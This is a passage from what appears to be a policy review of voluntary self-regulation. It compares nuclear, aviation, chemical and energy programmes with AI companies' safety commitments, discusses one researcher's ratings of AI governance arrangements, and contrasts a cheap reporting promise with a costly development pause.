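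This is one of the clearest successes in the review, but it does not show how much shared exposure contributed, because egg producers also had specific rules, outside audits, a label that shoppers recognised and an obvious commercial reason to restore confidence.

The risk that one company's failure could hurt the rest of its industry is not enough by itself to make self-regulation work. McEntaggart and colleagues name finance, along with nuclear power and chemicals, as an industry with this risk, yet the RSPB points to a series of self-regulatory failures in financial services. Companies may have good reason to worry about a careless competitor but no way to inspect or discipline it.

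### Six cases side by side

The table applies the seven conditions to six cases. The entries are judgements based on the evidence in earlier sections.

| | INPO (nuclear power) | CAST (aviation) | Responsible Care | 33/50 | Danish energy agreements | White House AI commitments, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial benefit | Yes | Probably | Mainly from preventing accidents | Some | Yes, a tax rebate | Varies by promise |
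| Precise promise | Yes | For the industry as a whole | No | For total releases only | Yes | Mostly no |
| Outside checking | Yes | Yes, by the regulator | Certification from 2005 | Public data, but no known audits | Yes | None required |
| Penalty or exclusion | Yes, but no suspensions by 2022 | Closer scrutiny | No expulsions in its first decade | No | Yes | No |
| Regulatory threat | Strong regulator | Strong regulator | Unknown | Yes | Tax already in force | Weak |
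| Wide coverage | All operators | Nearly all airline flights | About one company in ten | Under three fifths of releases | Unknown | Most leading US developers |
| Shared exposure | Yes | Probably | Yes, especially to accidents | Unknown | Little | Partly |
| Result | Probably safer | Probably safer | Fewer accidents, no clear cut in pollution | Little or no effect | Energy savings of 2% to 8% | Effect unknown |

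These cases can rule out some simple theories. The Danish agreements appear to have saved energy with little shared exposure, so shared exposure is not always necessary. A numerical target and a believable threat are not always enough for success, since the 33/50 programme had a target and an unusually believable threat.

The cases cannot show which condition matters most. INPO appears to meet all seven, so its success is not evidence for any one condition over the others. INPO, CAST and the Danish agreements all had both outside checking and some form of penalty, while 33/50 and the White House commitments had neither, so checking alone would explain these five cases as well as penalties alone would.

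The disappointing results of certification under Responsible Care cannot settle this either, because the programme also lacked a precise pollution target.

Seven conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 128 ways, and six cases cover at most six of them. More cases would help only if they included unusual combinations, such as strict audits without penalties. The results in the last row also measure different things, so even a larger table would not support a precise ranking.

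### How one researcher rated AI companies' commitments

Another approach is to judge how well an arrangement is designed, without waiting for results. In April 2026, Rost did this for six arrangements, including the EU's AI Act, American regulation of medical devices that use AI, and frontier developers' voluntary commitments. Rost rated each one as strong, adequate, strained or failing on six questions from political theory:

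- Do the people it affects get reasons they could accept?
- Can an independent body demand explanations and impose consequences?
- Can outsiders correct or stop the AI system?
- Can affected people challenge decisions?
- Does authority sit at the right level, such as local or national?
- Would the arrangement survive if one part failed?

The voluntary commitments did worst of the six arrangements. They were failing on four of the six questions and strained on the other two, which concerned correcting the system and the level of authority. No other arrangement was failing on more than one question. Rost's main complaint is that the companies write the standards, run the tests and interpret the results themselves.

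These ratings depend heavily on one person's judgement, since Rost both devised the framework and applied it. Rost gave the companies some credit for being able to correct their own models, but acknowledges that another reviewer could reasonably choose "failing". Rost rated Britain's AI Security Institute "failing" on the same question because it cannot compel companies to change a model. But the companies it tests can correct their own models just as well, so the two ratings are hard to reconcile.

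The rating for level of authority also seems generous. Under Rost's criteria, a fully private arrangement is failing if no public authority oversees an activity with a large effect on the public, but Rost rated the commitments as strained. A strict reader could therefore find five or six failures instead of four, though a more lenient one might give the companies credit for the outside testing they had already allowed.

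Rost assessed how the commitments are designed, not whether companies keep them. A commitment's design doesn't determine whether a company keeps it or whether anyone enforces it. The ratings also predate the September 2026 accord, which added outside auditors but no outside penalties.

Rost acknowledges the same overlap problem that affects the older cases. The voluntary commitments cover the most capable AI systems and also have the weakest institutions, so the ratings cannot show whether the failures result from weak oversight or from the difficulty of overseeing such capable systems.

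### A cheap promise and a costly one

Suppose an AI company promises to publish a safety report on the day it releases a model. The report takes little extra work if the company has already run the tests, and it may reassure business customers. The promise has a deadline, unlike the Seoul commitment on public reporting, so anyone can see whether the company has broken it.

Wide coverage would help this promise but is not essential, because one company's report is useful to its customers even if its competitors publish nothing. The main weakness is that outsiders cannot easily tell whether the report is accurate. An independent auditor or a penalty for false statements could help.

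Now suppose the company promises to stop developing a dangerous model until its safeguards are ready, even if that takes six months. Most of the conditions are missing:

- The company may lose far more in market share than it gains in reputation.
- Test results may not show clearly whether the model has reached the danger level.
- Outsiders may not know whether training has continued inside the company.
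- No one can fine the company for breaking the promise itself, and the threat of a federal law is weak.
- A competitor that keeps going could create the same danger.

Shared exposure offers some help, but each company would still prefer its competitors to do the pausing.

The RSPB advises against voluntary approaches when success requires high participation and compliance, when companies have little flexibility in what they must do and when, or when the risks are irreversible or poorly understood. A pause to prevent an AI catastrophe meets all these conditions. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 show that a company may still stop when its own systems are in danger, but neither halted its work for close to six months.

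An agreement among all frontier developers would make a long pause less damaging to each of them, but they would still need a precise trigger and a way to verify that the others had stopped. Governments could monitor the pause and penalize violations, but a pause that depended on governments would be closer to co-regulation than to a voluntary promise.
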